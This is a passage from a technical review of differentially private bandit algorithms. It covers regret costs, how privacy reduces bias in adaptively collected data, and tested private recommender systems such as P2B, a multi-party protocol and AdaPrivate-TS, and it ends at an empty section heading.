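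The table applies the formula to A and B over a million choices. It gives only the leading term, which becomes accurate as the run gets longer.

| ε | People who must receive B | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 or more, or no privacy | 170 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 326 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 735 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 6,950 | 1,390 |

Halving ε from 1 to 0.5 costs about six recoveries in a million patients. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 costs more than 1,200.

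The threshold of 0.81 is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio between the arms. The odds of recovery are 1.5 on A and 0.67 on B, so the ratio is 2.25, and ln 2.25 is 0.81. For articles with click rates of 5% and 4%, the threshold is 0.23. For A and B, the 2022 bound had left open the possibility that privacy added no regret down to ε = 0.07.

In a simulation in the 2022 paper, privacy seemed to add no regret even at quite small ε. One arm had a success rate of 80% and the other four had 10%, and the better algorithm's regret stopped depending on ε above about 0.3. The exact threshold for these arms is 3.6. Between those two values, the algorithm's other inefficiencies probably hid the regret that privacy added.

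Azize and colleagues also disproved a conjecture by Hu and colleagues (2021) that an optimal private algorithm must forget old rewards. Their algorithms still use each raw reward in only one noisy sum, but they add each new sum to the old ones instead of replacing them. Adding noisy sums is post-processing, so it doesn't increase ε. The noise accumulates, but there are so few sums that it hardly matters in a long run.

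In short runs with strong privacy, discarding earlier data can reduce error. Suppose an arm has had 1,023 people in ten blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. At ε = 1, using all the blocks gives a total error of 0.016, while using only the last gives 0.022. At ε = 0.1, where privacy is stronger, using all the blocks gives 0.046 and using only the last gives 0.035. The proof that keeping all the data is optimal applies in the limit of long runs, which a trial with strong privacy may never approach.

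In simulations of a million choices among five arms, the algorithms that keep old rewards had less regret than the other private algorithms tested, in some cases as little as a tenth. Some of these simulations used ε = 0.25.

### Thompson sampling's built-in noise

Thompson sampling already chooses at random, so it may not need added noise to be private. *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB* (2025) calls this a natural question, because private algorithms and Thompson sampling both add noise to estimated averages.

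The answer is yes for the version with Gaussian priors, but the resulting ε is large. After n results, this version draws a value for an arm from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(n + 1). Changing one reward moves the centre of the curve by at most 1/(n + 1). The spread is therefore much wider than the shift, especially when n is large, and a single draw reveals little about any one reward. Ou and colleagues proved that each choice among N arms is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

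ε = √(ln((N − 1)/(2δ))) / (2√2).

With two arms and δ = 1 in 10 million, ε is about 1.4 for each choice. That is a reasonable guarantee for one choice, but an observer of a trial sees them all. For 100 patients, simple addition gives ε = 139 and δ = 1 in 100,000, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee in practice. The paper's own formula for a whole run gives an even higher ε here, because it improves on simple addition only when the ε of each choice is small.

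In an earlier analysis, *On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2018) found a smaller total ε, of order (ln T)² for a run of T choices, with δ = 1/T⁴. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, this is about 21 for 100 choices and 191 for a million. To reach a chosen ε, they multiply the variance of each draw by (ln T)²/ε. In a run of 1,000 choices at ε = 1, this raises the standard deviation for an arm with 99 results from 0.1 to 0.69, which is too wide for a draw to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one.

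A useful ε therefore still requires extra noise or fewer updates. In 2022 Hu and Hegde reduced the number of updates by combining Thompson sampling with episodes, which gave about the same regret guarantee as the private UCB rules.

### Regression with private sums

An algorithm that takes context into account usually uses a linear model, because it cannot keep a separate average for every kind of person. The model describes each option for each person by d numbers, called features, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them. The algorithm learns the d weights from everyone's data by regression and adds a UCB bonus to the predicted reward of options whose features it has rarely tried.

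Regression with a single feature x and a reward y needs only two running sums, because the estimated weight is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x². Shariff and Sheffet keep the equivalent sums for d features in one table with d + 1 rows and columns, and maintain it with the binary-tree method. The weights computed from this table are private, and the algorithm applies them to the next person's exact features, as joint DP allows.

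Noise in a denominator can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the true sums are 30 and 50, so the weight is 30/50, or 0.6. If the noise adds 10 to the first sum and subtracts 45 from the second, the estimate becomes 40/5, or 8. Shariff and Sheffet therefore add a constant to the denominator that is large enough to outweigh the noise. With a constant of 100, the estimate is 40/105, or about 0.38. This is too low but stable, and the distortion shrinks as the true sums grow.

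Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term of the regret bound is √T · d^(3/4) / √ε, so dividing ε by four doubles that term. The contexts can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, but the rewards must follow the linear model on average, with the same weights for everybody.

### The extra price of local privacy

Global and joint DP need only one draw of noise per average or partial sum, but under local DP every person adds their own noise, and the total never becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. If each person adds Laplace noise to a yes-or-no reward, the noise in an average of n rewards has a standard deviation of about 1.41/(ε√n). At ε = 1, that is 2.8 times the sampling error for any n.

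Randomly flipping the rewards works better. For the flipping scheme described earlier, Ren and colleagues proved a regret bound that exceeds the ordinary UCB bound by a factor of

((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))².

In Ren and colleagues' regret bounds, randomly flipping outcomes adds a factor of 4.7 at ε = 1, compared with 25 for Laplace noise, and about 400 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, flipping shrinks a 20-point gap between two treatments to one point, and a gap 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many people to detect. Ren and colleagues also proved that, for small ε, the regret of any locally private algorithm must grow in proportion to 1/ε², so a better algorithm cannot avoid most of this increase. Under global DP, the number of patients on the worse treatment had to rise only from 170 to 735 at ε = 0.1.

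The difference persists when the algorithm uses context. Pavlovic, Salgia and Zhao (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections*, studied kernel methods, which predict a reward from the rewards of similar past cases and can follow almost any smooth curve. Writing γ for the effective number of features, which usually grows slowly with T, their regret bounds are, apart from logarithms,

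- √(γT) + γ/ε under joint DP
- √(γT) + γ√T/ε under local DP.

The local privacy term is √T times as large as the joint one. With T = 1 million choices, γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the joint term is 100, the local term is 100,000, and the non-private term is about 3,200. The formulas omit constants, so these numbers are only useful for comparing the terms.

The method of Shariff and Sheffet does not work for kernel models, which can have infinitely many features, because it would have to store sums over all of them. Pavlovic and colleagues approximate the model with a limited number of randomly chosen features and add noise to the weights of those features. They also replace the matrix that describes the real contexts with an independent copy that has the same statistical properties. This hides the real contexts without increasing ε, but it requires additional contexts from the same population. Their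 proof assumes that people arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover a news site whose readership changes between morning and night.

### Click probabilities and other curved models

A straight line fits clicks and recoveries poorly because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, avoid this by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. No formula gives their weights directly from a few sums, so a computer has to approach the answer in many small steps, each of which needs noise.

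Sarmasarkar refits the model only when the data have changed substantially, so the number of refits grows with ln T rather than T. Under joint DP, the main part of the regret is then about the same as without privacy, but privacy adds a term that grows with √(T/ε). The best known lower bound for that term is of order d/ε, which does not grow with T. *Beyond Covariance Matrix* closed the same gap for linear models in 2025, but its method depends on a direct formula for the weights, which curved models lack. For curved models, nobody knows whether privacy makes the extra √T unavoidable or a better method could remove it.

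Sarmasarkar tested the joint-DP algorithm on simulated data with 20 options, three features and 5,000 rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. The columns show the regret for three problems, ordered from the steepest curves on the left to the flattest on the right.

| Algorithm | Mild | Medium | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB, not private | 1,400 | 1,943 | 2,323 |
| GLOC, not private | 385 | 632 | 1,347 |
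| Private, ε = 4 | 674 | 721 | 744 |
| Private, ε = 6 | 517 | 547 | 559 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 426 | 445 | 453 |
| RS-GLinUCB, not private | 290 | 170 | 201 |

The private algorithm builds on RS-GLinUCB, so the last row is the fairest comparison. Privacy multiplied the regret by 1.5 to 2.6 at ε = 8 and by 2.3 to 4.2 at ε = 4. The private algorithm still had lower regret than GLM-UCB on every problem, so a poor choice of base algorithm can increase regret more than privacy does.

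But the privacy in this experiment was very weak. At ε = 4, an attacker's 50% suspicion about a user can rise to 98% even if δ were zero, and the δ of 0.02 would allow a procedure to expose about 100 of the 5,000 users completely. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how much performance would be lost under a guarantee that would reassure a patient.

### One private fit per batch

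*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, September 2026) extends the episode idea to almost any prediction model. Its algorithm divides people into batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After each batch, it uses a private regression procedure to fit a model to that batch alone, then discards the data. The model sets the probability of choosing each option in the next batch, with higher probabilities for options predicted to do better. Each person's data enter at most one fit, so every fit can use the full ε.

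The guarantee covers the series of fitted models and the rules for choosing from them. If those rules are public, each person's phone can apply them to that person's own context, which gives joint DP. For a model chosen from a finite list, the regret bound is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + 1/√ε, which is 2 at ε = 1 and about 4.2 at ε = 0.1. Unlike the additive γ/ε term for kernel methods, this factor matters just as much in longer runs, although a sharper proof might reduce it.

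The regret proof assumes that people arrive independently from a fixed population and that the true average reward matches one of the models on the list. The privacy proof assumes only that each person takes part once. A wrong model could therefore lead to poor recommendations without weakening anyone's privacy.

Attias and colleagues tested this on 100 public classification datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 rounds each, with ε from 1 to 8 and δ = 1 in 100,000. They treated each label as an arm and told the algorithm only whether its guess was right. On two of the three datasets they report in detail, a version with an extra bonus for rarely tried arms did best at ε = 1 and came close to a model given every correct label. A private UCB rule based on linear regression was among the worst performers on both.

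Part of the reason may be that a UCB rule acts on each noisy fit immediately, while the new method shifts its probabilities gradually. The researchers also chose the best settings for each algorithm, dataset and ε by comparing final results over repeated runs. A live website cannot show the same visitors several versions of its algorithm and keep the best one, and any tuning on their clicks would use some of the privacy budget.

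## How privacy reduces bias in adaptively collected data

The noise in a private bandit algorithm reduces reward, but it can also make estimates from the data less biased. After a trial or an advertising test, researchers usually want to know how well each arm works, including the arms that lost. The obvious estimate is the average outcome of the people who received an arm, but this average tends to be too low if the arm's early results influenced how many people received it. Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, proved that differential privacy limits this bias. The result applies even when the data isn't sensitive.

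### Why the averages come out too low

Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients. Researchers give it to one patient, and give it to a second only if the first recovers.

| What happens | Probability | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first patient does not recover and the researchers drop the treatment | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first patient recovers and the second does not | 1/4 | 1/2 |
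| Both patients recover | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, although the true rate is 1/2. The bias is −0.125.

If 1,000 hospitals ran this trial, they would treat about 1,500 patients and about 750, or half, would recover. The error appears only when each hospital calculates its own average. A hospital stops with an average of 0 if its first patient does not recover, but if the first patient recovers, it treats a second, whose result tends to pull the average back from 1 towards 1/2.

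*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that under many bandit algorithms, including UCB rules and Thompson sampling, an arm's observed average is biased below its true average. The proof requires that a higher observed average never makes the algorithm less likely to choose an arm, and that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. The bias can be large in short runs. In simulations of two arms with true averages of 1 and 0.75 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, a UCB rule had a bias of −0.29 after 16 choices.

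Not every kind of adaptivity pushes the average down. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that stopping early because of good results pushes it up, as does reporting only the arm that did best. If researchers keep giving the treatment above until the first patient recovers and then stop, the expected average is 0.69. For an arm fixed in advance, they give the exact formula

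bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / (expected number of tries).

In the two-patient example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which gives −0.125 again.

### What randomised choices change

Now suppose the researchers randomise the decision to continue. With ε = 1, they follow the original rule 73% of the time and do the opposite 27% of the time. Some unlucky treatments now get another chance, and some lucky ones do not get a second patient. The expected average rises to 0.442, so the bias shrinks to −0.058. For any ε it is

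−(1/8) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The bias is −0.006 at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 0. But at ε = 0 the researchers are tossing a fair coin, so the first patient's result doesn't affect what they do next.

Neel and Roth's theorem covers any bandit algorithm whose allocation sequence is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to rewards between 0 and 1. If an arm's true average is μ and the run has T choices, the bias of its observed average is at most

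(e^ε − 1 + Tδ) · μ.

For small ε and δ = 0, this is roughly εμ. The observed average here is the plain average of the true outcomes. The noise affects only the choices, and the analyst adds none afterwards. (An average that is itself safe to publish needs further protection, which *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* and *Beyond ATE* (2025) treat as a separate requirement.)

To prove the δ = 0 case, let N be the number of people who receive the arm. Each of their outcomes has weight 1/N in the average, and everyone else's outcome has weight 0, so the weights add up to 1. In the original two-patient trial, the first patient's outcome has weight 1/2 if the patient recovers and weight 1 if not. The average is biased because it gives failures more weight than successes.

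The allocation sequence determines the weights, so by post-processing the weights are as private as the sequence. Changing one person's outcome can therefore change that person's expected weight by a factor of at most e^ε, which means the expected average lies between e^(−ε)·μ and e^ε·μ. The same reasoning applies to early stopping and the choice of a winner, as long as the private output includes the stopping time and the final recommendation, as in Jourdan and Azize's dose-finding definition.

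The bound is loose. In the two-patient example, it allows a bias of 0.86 at ε = 1, although an average between 0 and 1 with a true value of 1/2 cannot be biased by more than 1/2. At ε = 0.1 it allows 0.053, more than eight times the actual bias.

### Why contexts need no protection

Bias arises because a person's outcome affects how much that outcome counts later. Contexts do not cause this bias, since the algorithm receives them before choosing and nobody is trying to estimate them. Neel and Roth therefore require privacy only for the rewards. Their algorithm for linear models can use each patient's exact genotype, which avoids the linear regret described earlier. It also needs less noise than an algorithm that hides contexts, but it does not keep the genotype secret.

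The stated bound on the bias of these models' predictions is e^ε − 1. One step of the proof treats every person's influence on a prediction as positive, but in regression it can be negative. For example, when a line is fitted through several points, raising the result at one end can lower the prediction at the other. The stated bound may therefore be too small for some sets of contexts. The step is sound if the model keeps a separate average for each genotype.

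### The link to adaptive data analysis

A related problem arises when researchers reuse a dataset to decide what to test next. Suppose they compare 100 blood markers, all unrelated to recovery, in 50 patients, pick the one most strongly associated with recovery, and test it on the same patients at the 5% level. If the markers are independent, the chance that the chosen marker passes is 99.4%. The test is misleading because the researchers used the same data to choose the marker and to test it.

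In 2015 Dwork and other researchers showed that differential privacy limits the error that arises when an analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers from the same data. If the analyst sees only private answers, the next question cannot depend much on any one record, so results on this dataset resemble those on a fresh one.

Neel and Roth connect the two problems with the table of potential outcomes described earlier, which has a row for each person and a column for each arm. They imagine that the whole table is filled in before the trial starts. Each choice of arm is then the answer to a question about a fixed dataset, with the bandit algorithm as the analyst, so existing theorems about private analysis apply to the algorithm.

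This gives researchers a correction for almost any hypothesis test. They may even choose the test after looking at the allocation sequence, for example by testing the most frequently chosen arm, but not after looking at the outcomes. They then have to use a stricter significance threshold. The next table applies the formula to 500 patients and a 5% false-positive rate, including one percentage point for the chance that the underlying bound fails.

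| ε | A result counts as significant if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | about 10^(−126) |

At ε = 1, the correction rules out every realistic finding. It is mild only if ε is around 1/√T or less, which is about 0.045 for 500 patients. But by the rough calculation in the previous section, an algorithm with ε = 0.05 needs about 620 patients on the worse treatment alone to reliably tell a 60% cure rate from a 40% one, which is more than the trial has in total.

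### How well it works in practice

Neel and Roth also ran simulations with 20 arms, 500 choices and ε = 0.05. The average size of the bias was 0.0698 for an ordinary UCB rule and 0.00176 for a private one, about 40 times smaller.

Most of the reduction in bias probably comes from the algorithm barely adapting to rewards. In the published version of the private algorithm, an arm with 25 tries gets a noise allowance of more than 6,000, although rewards range from 0 to 1. The scores depend almost entirely on the noise and on how often the algorithm has tried each arm. Giving every arm to 25 people would have removed the bias completely without a privacy mechanism.

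They acknowledge that their private algorithm achieves useful regret only in very long runs. In a second simulation, with 100,000 choices among five arms, the private algorithm had regret similar to the ordinary one and about a seventh of the bias. But they set ε to 400, which is too large to guarantee anything. The result suggests that a little randomness can reduce bias a lot, although the theorem does not explain why.

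In theory, the trade-off between bias and regret improves as the number of choices, T, grows. With K arms, ε can fall to about (ln T)^1.5/√(KT) without making the worst-case regret grow faster. For two arms, ignoring constants, that is 0.04 with a million choices and 0.49 with 500. With 500 choices, the theorem's bound on the bias would still be 63% of the true average.

Ignoring this bias can lead to much worse errors. In a third simulation, Neel and Roth had a linear UCB algorithm make 500 choices among five arms. They then tested whether a certain feature affected the reward of the arm it chose most often. The feature had no effect, but the standard test found one in 76% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

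### Removing bias without privacy

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard correction. The analyst divides each outcome by the probability that the algorithm would choose that arm for that person, sums the results, and divides by the total number of people in the trial. In the two-patient example with ε = 1, the second patient receives the treatment with probability 0.73 or 0.27, depending on the first result. With these weights, the expected estimate is exactly 1/2.

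Weighting increases variance. If the first patient does not recover, but the second receives the treatment anyway and recovers, the estimated recovery rate is 186%. The weighted estimate has a mean squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.19 for the biased average. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of an algorithm that usually picks the best-looking arm and sometimes explores at random. Weighting removed the bias but multiplied the squared error by 2.4 to 4.

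Weighting needs random choices with known probabilities, but not a small ε. The weighted estimate remains unbiased even if the researchers follow the original rule 99% of the time, although some weights then reach 100. Weighting cannot correct the bias in the original trial, where a treatment that fails once has no chance of a second patient, or under a deterministic UCB rule, which also gives some treatments zero probability.

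*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) reduced the variance by giving less influence to outcomes with extreme weights. The method produces valid confidence intervals in large samples even if the probability of choosing an arm keeps falling, as long as the algorithm does not abandon the arm altogether. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extended adaptive weights to models such as logistic regression.

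Holding back data is a simpler way to remove the bias. If the algorithm learns from only half of the people who receive each arm, the average outcome of the other half is unbiased. The allocation sequence is also perfectly private for the held-back people, since their outcomes never influence it. When Nie and colleagues simulated runs of 8 to 40 choices, the held-back average had a squared error between 1% and 35% higher than that of the ordinary average. In runs of 1,000 choices by an algorithm that always picks the best-looking arm, its squared error was 5% to 10% lower. But in a trial, the algorithm would ignore half of the evidence about which treatment is better.

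### When ordinary averages are good enough

Some bandit algorithms need no correction in long runs. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) proved that under a standard UCB rule, the number of times each arm is chosen settles close to a predictable value, a property statisticians call stability. The bias then becomes small compared with the width of an ordinary confidence interval, so the interval is valid even though the rule has no privacy. Shorter runs can still be badly biased, as the 500-choice simulation showed.

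Thompson sampling is stable if one arm is clearly best, but not if two arms are equally good. In simulations of 10,000 choices between two identical arms, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, found that the first arm's share could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the usual confidence intervals missed the true average too often. They fixed this by widening the distributions from which the algorithm draws, multiplying the variance by about 10 in a test with four arms. For private Thompson sampling, the factor of (ln T)²/ε given in the previous section would be about 85 for the same number of choices at ε = 1. Valid intervals therefore seem to need much less noise than privacy does. They may not need extra noise at all, since *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) gets them by adding a bonus to each arm's estimated average.

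Stable algorithms must accept somewhat higher worst-case regret. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) showed in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* that nine refined UCB rules with the best possible worst-case regret are unstable. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* that no algorithm can combine their version of stability with worst-case regret of order √T. The extra regret can be as small as a logarithmic factor, and *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) achieves a similar compromise for linear models with context.

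The best method therefore depends on what the researchers know in advance. If they have fixed their question and recorded the choice probabilities, adaptive weighting is the natural option. If a stable algorithm runs for a long time, ordinary intervals are enough. If the researchers may stop at any moment, they can use intervals that hold at every sample size, though Praharaj and Khamaru note that these are often substantially wider. Differential privacy is most useful when an algorithm will make very many choices, already needs a small ε to protect people, and produces data for analyses not yet planned. A website with millions of visitors may meet those conditions, but a trial with a few hundred patients almost never will.

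## Private recommendation systems that have been built and tested

Almost everything known about private recommendation comes from stored or simulated data, even though large websites have enough visitors for privacy noise to matter little. *Privacy-Preserving Bandits* (Malekzadeh, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) describes the most complete design, P2B, which was developed partly at the browser company Brave. A bandit algorithm that runs entirely on a user's device keeps the user's clicks private, but it recommends badly at first because it has to learn everything from one person. P2B lets devices learn from each other without sending full records to a server.

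### One click through P2B

Suppose Anna's browser summarises her recent reading as a context of 0.7 health, 0.1 sport and 0.2 politics. There are 66 possible contexts if the three numbers add up to 1 and each is rounded to one decimal place. P2B groups similar contexts under a shared code, so with six codes, each would stand for about eleven contexts.

1. The algorithm on Anna's laptop uses her exact context to choose an article, and she clicks on it.
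2. With probability p, the laptop reports one of her interactions. Otherwise it sends nothing.
3. The report contains her context code, the article and the result, for example "code 4, article 12, clicked".
4. A shuffler on secure hardware removes her internet address, mixes her report with others, and discards any report whose code is too rare in the batch.
5. The server updates a shared model from the remaining reports, and other devices download it as a starting point.

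### Where the ε of 0.69 comes from

Malekzadeh and colleagues used p = 1/2 in all their experiments and report an ε of about 0.69. Their formula is

ε = ln(p(2 − p)/(1 − p) + (1 − p)),

which simplifies to ln(1/(1 − p)). With probability 1 − p, Anna's laptop sends nothing, and the server receives exactly what it would have received without her. Any set of reports is therefore at least 1 − p times as likely with Anna as without her. The bound in the other direction relies on the crowd. If many people share her code, an extra report with that code could easily have come from one of them.

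At p = 1/2, ε is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 67%. Reporting a quarter of the time lowers ε to 0.29, and reporting 90% of the time raises it to 2.3.

δ accounts for the risk that the crowd is too small. Malekzadeh and colleagues show that δ falls exponentially as the shuffler's threshold rises, but they do not give a value for δ. In their advertising test, the shuffler kept a code if at least ten reports in the batch had it. With p = 1/2, a direct calculation gives a δ of about 0.8% in the worst case, when 11 or 12 other people share Anna's code. That is much too high for a system with thousands of users. Malekzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets had too few users for some settings.

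A more serious gap is that the threshold counts only context codes. Suppose ten people with code 4 send reports, and only Anna's is about a guide to living with bipolar disorder. The shuffler passes her report on because code 4 is common enough. The server can then receive a report of a click on that guide if Anna clicked, but never if she did not. No finite ε allows this difference, and the δ needed to cover it could be close to 1/2. The reported ε therefore applies to Anna's context but not to her click.

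The shuffler could instead require ten reports with the same code, item and result. But in the advertising test, 3,000 devices would send about 1,500 reports at p = 1/2. With 32 codes, 40 types of advertisement and two possible results, there are 2,560 combinations, so the shuffler would discard most of the data.

The ε also covers only one report per person. If a device sends m reports, the total is mε, so one report a month for a year would bring it to 8.3.

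### What sharing gained

Malekzadeh and colleagues compared P2B with purely local learning and with full sharing, in which devices send their original contexts to the server. They first simulated between 1,000 and a million users, with 10 to 50 possible actions and only ten interactions per device. Starting from a shared model more than doubled the reward compared with purely local learning. Full sharing did better than P2B overall, although P2B sometimes did better when contexts had few features. When p was reduced from 1/2 to 1/4, P2B needed about 100,000 users instead of 50,000 to reach the same performance.

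The P2B experiments also turned two classification datasets into bandit problems by revealing only whether the chosen label was right. MediaMill contains 43,907 video records and TextMining 28,596 texts. In each case, 70% of the devices contributed data and the other 30% were used for testing. P2B came within 2.6% of the accuracy of full sharing on MediaMill and within 3.6% on TextMining. Purely local learning was less accurate than both but improved with more interactions, so sharing helped new users most.

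On advertising data from the company Criteo, P2B scored 0.0025 higher than full sharing on what the paper calls the click-through rate. But the algorithm earned a reward when it chose the same type of advertisement as the historical log, so the score measures agreement with Criteo's past choices, not whether users would have clicked more.

Privacy probably did not cause the improvement either. P2B learned from 32 or 128 context codes, while full sharing used ten-number contexts, which take longer to learn from. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they could have tested it by giving the fully shared system the same codes.

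### Recommendations from several companies' data

P2B combines data from many users of one service. Sometimes the useful data about a single user belong to several companies. A travel site could suggest better itineraries if it knew a customer's flights and hotel bookings, but the airline and the hotel may not want to share that information. *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits* (Hannun, Knott and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook AI Research, presents a bandit algorithm for this situation.

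It uses secret sharing, which splits each number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose the airline wants to share the number 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The airline picks a random number, say 58, sends it to the hotel, and keeps 49. The pieces add up to 107, which becomes 07. The hotel can't work out the 7 from its piece because 58 was chosen at random. To add two secret numbers, each company adds its own pieces of them. Multiplication is harder and requires the companies to exchange messages.

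This lets the companies score every possible recommendation without seeing each other's data. The company that displays the recommendation learns which one was chosen, and the company that observes the customer's response learns only the response. The guarantee assumes that every company follows the protocol and that none collude.

Secret sharing cannot hide what the recommendation itself reveals. If the algorithm suggests a family resort only to people who have booked children's tickets, the travel site can guess that the customer has children. Hannun and colleagues limit this leak with random exploration. The algorithm usually picks the highest-scoring arm, but with probability x it picks any of the K arms at random. One recommendation then satisfies DP with

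ε = ln(K/x − K + 1),

which they round up to ln(K/x).

With ten arms and 10% exploration, ε is 4.5, which could let an observer's suspicion rise from 50% to 98.9%. Lowering ε to 1 requires 85% exploration, so the algorithm shows its preferred arm only 23% of the time. With a million arms and 10% exploration, ε is 16. Hannun and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy loss may be prohibitively large for web-scale recommendation.

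This ε covers a single recommendation. The customer's data also stay in the model and influence later recommendations, so a company that sees thousands of these recommendations could learn more about the customer.

Hannun and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. It made one pass through the 60,000 training images. The arms were the ten digits, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The encrypted version earned the same rewards as an ordinary version with the same amount of exploration. Some exploration increased the reward, because the algorithm must explore to learn, but the amount needed for strong privacy reduced the reward.

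Encryption made the algorithm almost 500 times slower in a test with two companies and ten arms. Both companies were programs on the same computer, so messages over a real network would slow it further. Finding the highest score among 100 arms took 34,000 times as long with encryption as without it. The algorithm also has to update the model for every arm after each recommendation, because updating only one would reveal which arm was chosen.

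### What the membership test measured

Hannun and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack. The attacker gives the trained model an image, sees which digit it chooses and whether the choice earns a reward, and compares the result with typical results for training images and for new ones. If the result is more typical of training images, the attacker guesses that the model was trained on that image.

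The attacker's advantage is the share of training images the attacker flags minus the share of new images it flags by mistake. An attacker that flags 51% of training images and 50% of new ones would have an advantage of one percentage point. The average advantage was 1 to 2 points early in training and soon fell below 0.75 points.

The test shows that this simple attack does not work well against this model. It provides little evidence that the DP guarantee was responsible, since an ε of 4.5 alone allows an advantage of 98 points. The model had only 200 weights and learned from up to 60,000 images, so it could memorise little about any one of them.

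The attacker also had very little information, because ten digits and two possible rewards give only 20 possible results, so thousands of images look identical. An average could hide a few highly exposed images, as it did in the medical datasets.

Most importantly, the test did not use the order of the choices. Hannun and colleagues note that an outside observer might see the full sequence of actions and rewards, which a stronger attack could use. An attacker might also exploit delays. If people respond to some recommendations faster than to others, the time before a reward arrives can reveal which recommendation was made, even with encryption.

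### Can Thompson sampling absorb the noise?

Random exploration costs reward, so it would be useful if privacy noise could replace some of it. Riyazat and Ukwatta make this argument for AdaPrivate-TS. Their algorithm learns the weights of a linear model from batches of 300 interactions and adds noise to each batch's total. Thompson sampling then draws random weights around the noisy estimate. With a single feature, the variance of a draw around the true estimate is

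v²/A + σ²/A²,

where v controls the ordinary exploration, σ is the size of the privacy noise, and A grows with the amount of data. The second term shrinks faster than the first. In their main setting v is 1, and σ is about 4.9 at ε = 1, so the privacy term is the smaller one once A exceeds 24.

Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each choice, so its errors even out and it recommends many different items. The privacy noise, however, stays the same for all 300 choices in a batch. If the noise makes a bad film look good, the algorithm favours that film throughout the batch, as a UCB rule would. Riyazat and Ukwatta's conclusion that Thompson sampling treats the noise as extra uncertainty and explores more is therefore only partly right.

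Their regret proof also counts only one batch's noise, while the algorithm adds every batch's noise to a running total. A run of 10,000 choices has 33 full batches, and by the end the accumulated noise is almost six times as large as in the proof. With a fixed batch size, the regret added by privacy would therefore grow roughly with √T, not with ln T as they state. The error does not affect the privacy guarantee.

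The experiments provide better evidence. The table gives the reward as a percentage of what a non-private UCB algorithm earned. The private UCB rule used the same batches and amount of noise.

| Dataset | Private algorithm | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Thompson sampling | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Synthetic | UCB | 95.2 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | Thompson sampling | 71.7 | 75.2 | 84.4 |
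| MovieLens (film ratings) | UCB | 71.7 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Jester (joke ratings) | Thompson sampling | 73.7 | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| Jester (joke ratings) | UCB | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

The main claim of 93–99% of non-private performance comes from the synthetic data. On real ratings at ε = 1, the algorithm lost more than a quarter of the reward. Some of that loss isn't due to privacy, since Thompson sampling without noise earned only about 94% of the reward on both real datasets.

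Thompson sampling had a clear advantage on Jester at ε = 2. On MovieLens, it had no advantage at ε = 1, and its lead at ε = 5 was smaller than the reported spread of about 6 points between runs. The noise may therefore harm Thompson sampling less than it harms a UCB rule, but any exploration it adds still comes with some loss of performance.

### What heavy users lose

AdaPrivate-TS protects each rating separately. Under its privacy accounting, an ε of 1 per rating becomes about 12 for someone with ten ratings and 28 for someone with twenty. The people who use a recommender most therefore get the weakest protection, and their long histories reveal the most about them.

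Riyazat and Ukwatta calculated how protecting all of a user's ratings with a total ε of 5 affects performance. Performance fell from 80% of the non-private level with one rating per user to 26% with five and 14% with ten. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 90.6% for ten ratings with the same method and total ε, but on synthetic data. They don't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much performance drops for users with many ratings.

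The proposed limit on how much each user can add to a batch raised the synthetic result to 96.4%. But the limit applies to each batch separately, so someone who rates films in ten batches would affect ten noisy totals. The stated privacy guarantee does not account for this.

The MovieLens features also come from users' ratings, so treating them as public leaves those ratings unprotected. Riyazat and Ukwatta tested a private method for computing the features, and it reduced performance by at most 3.2%. This suggests that this gap can be closed with a smaller loss of performance.

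### What companies use

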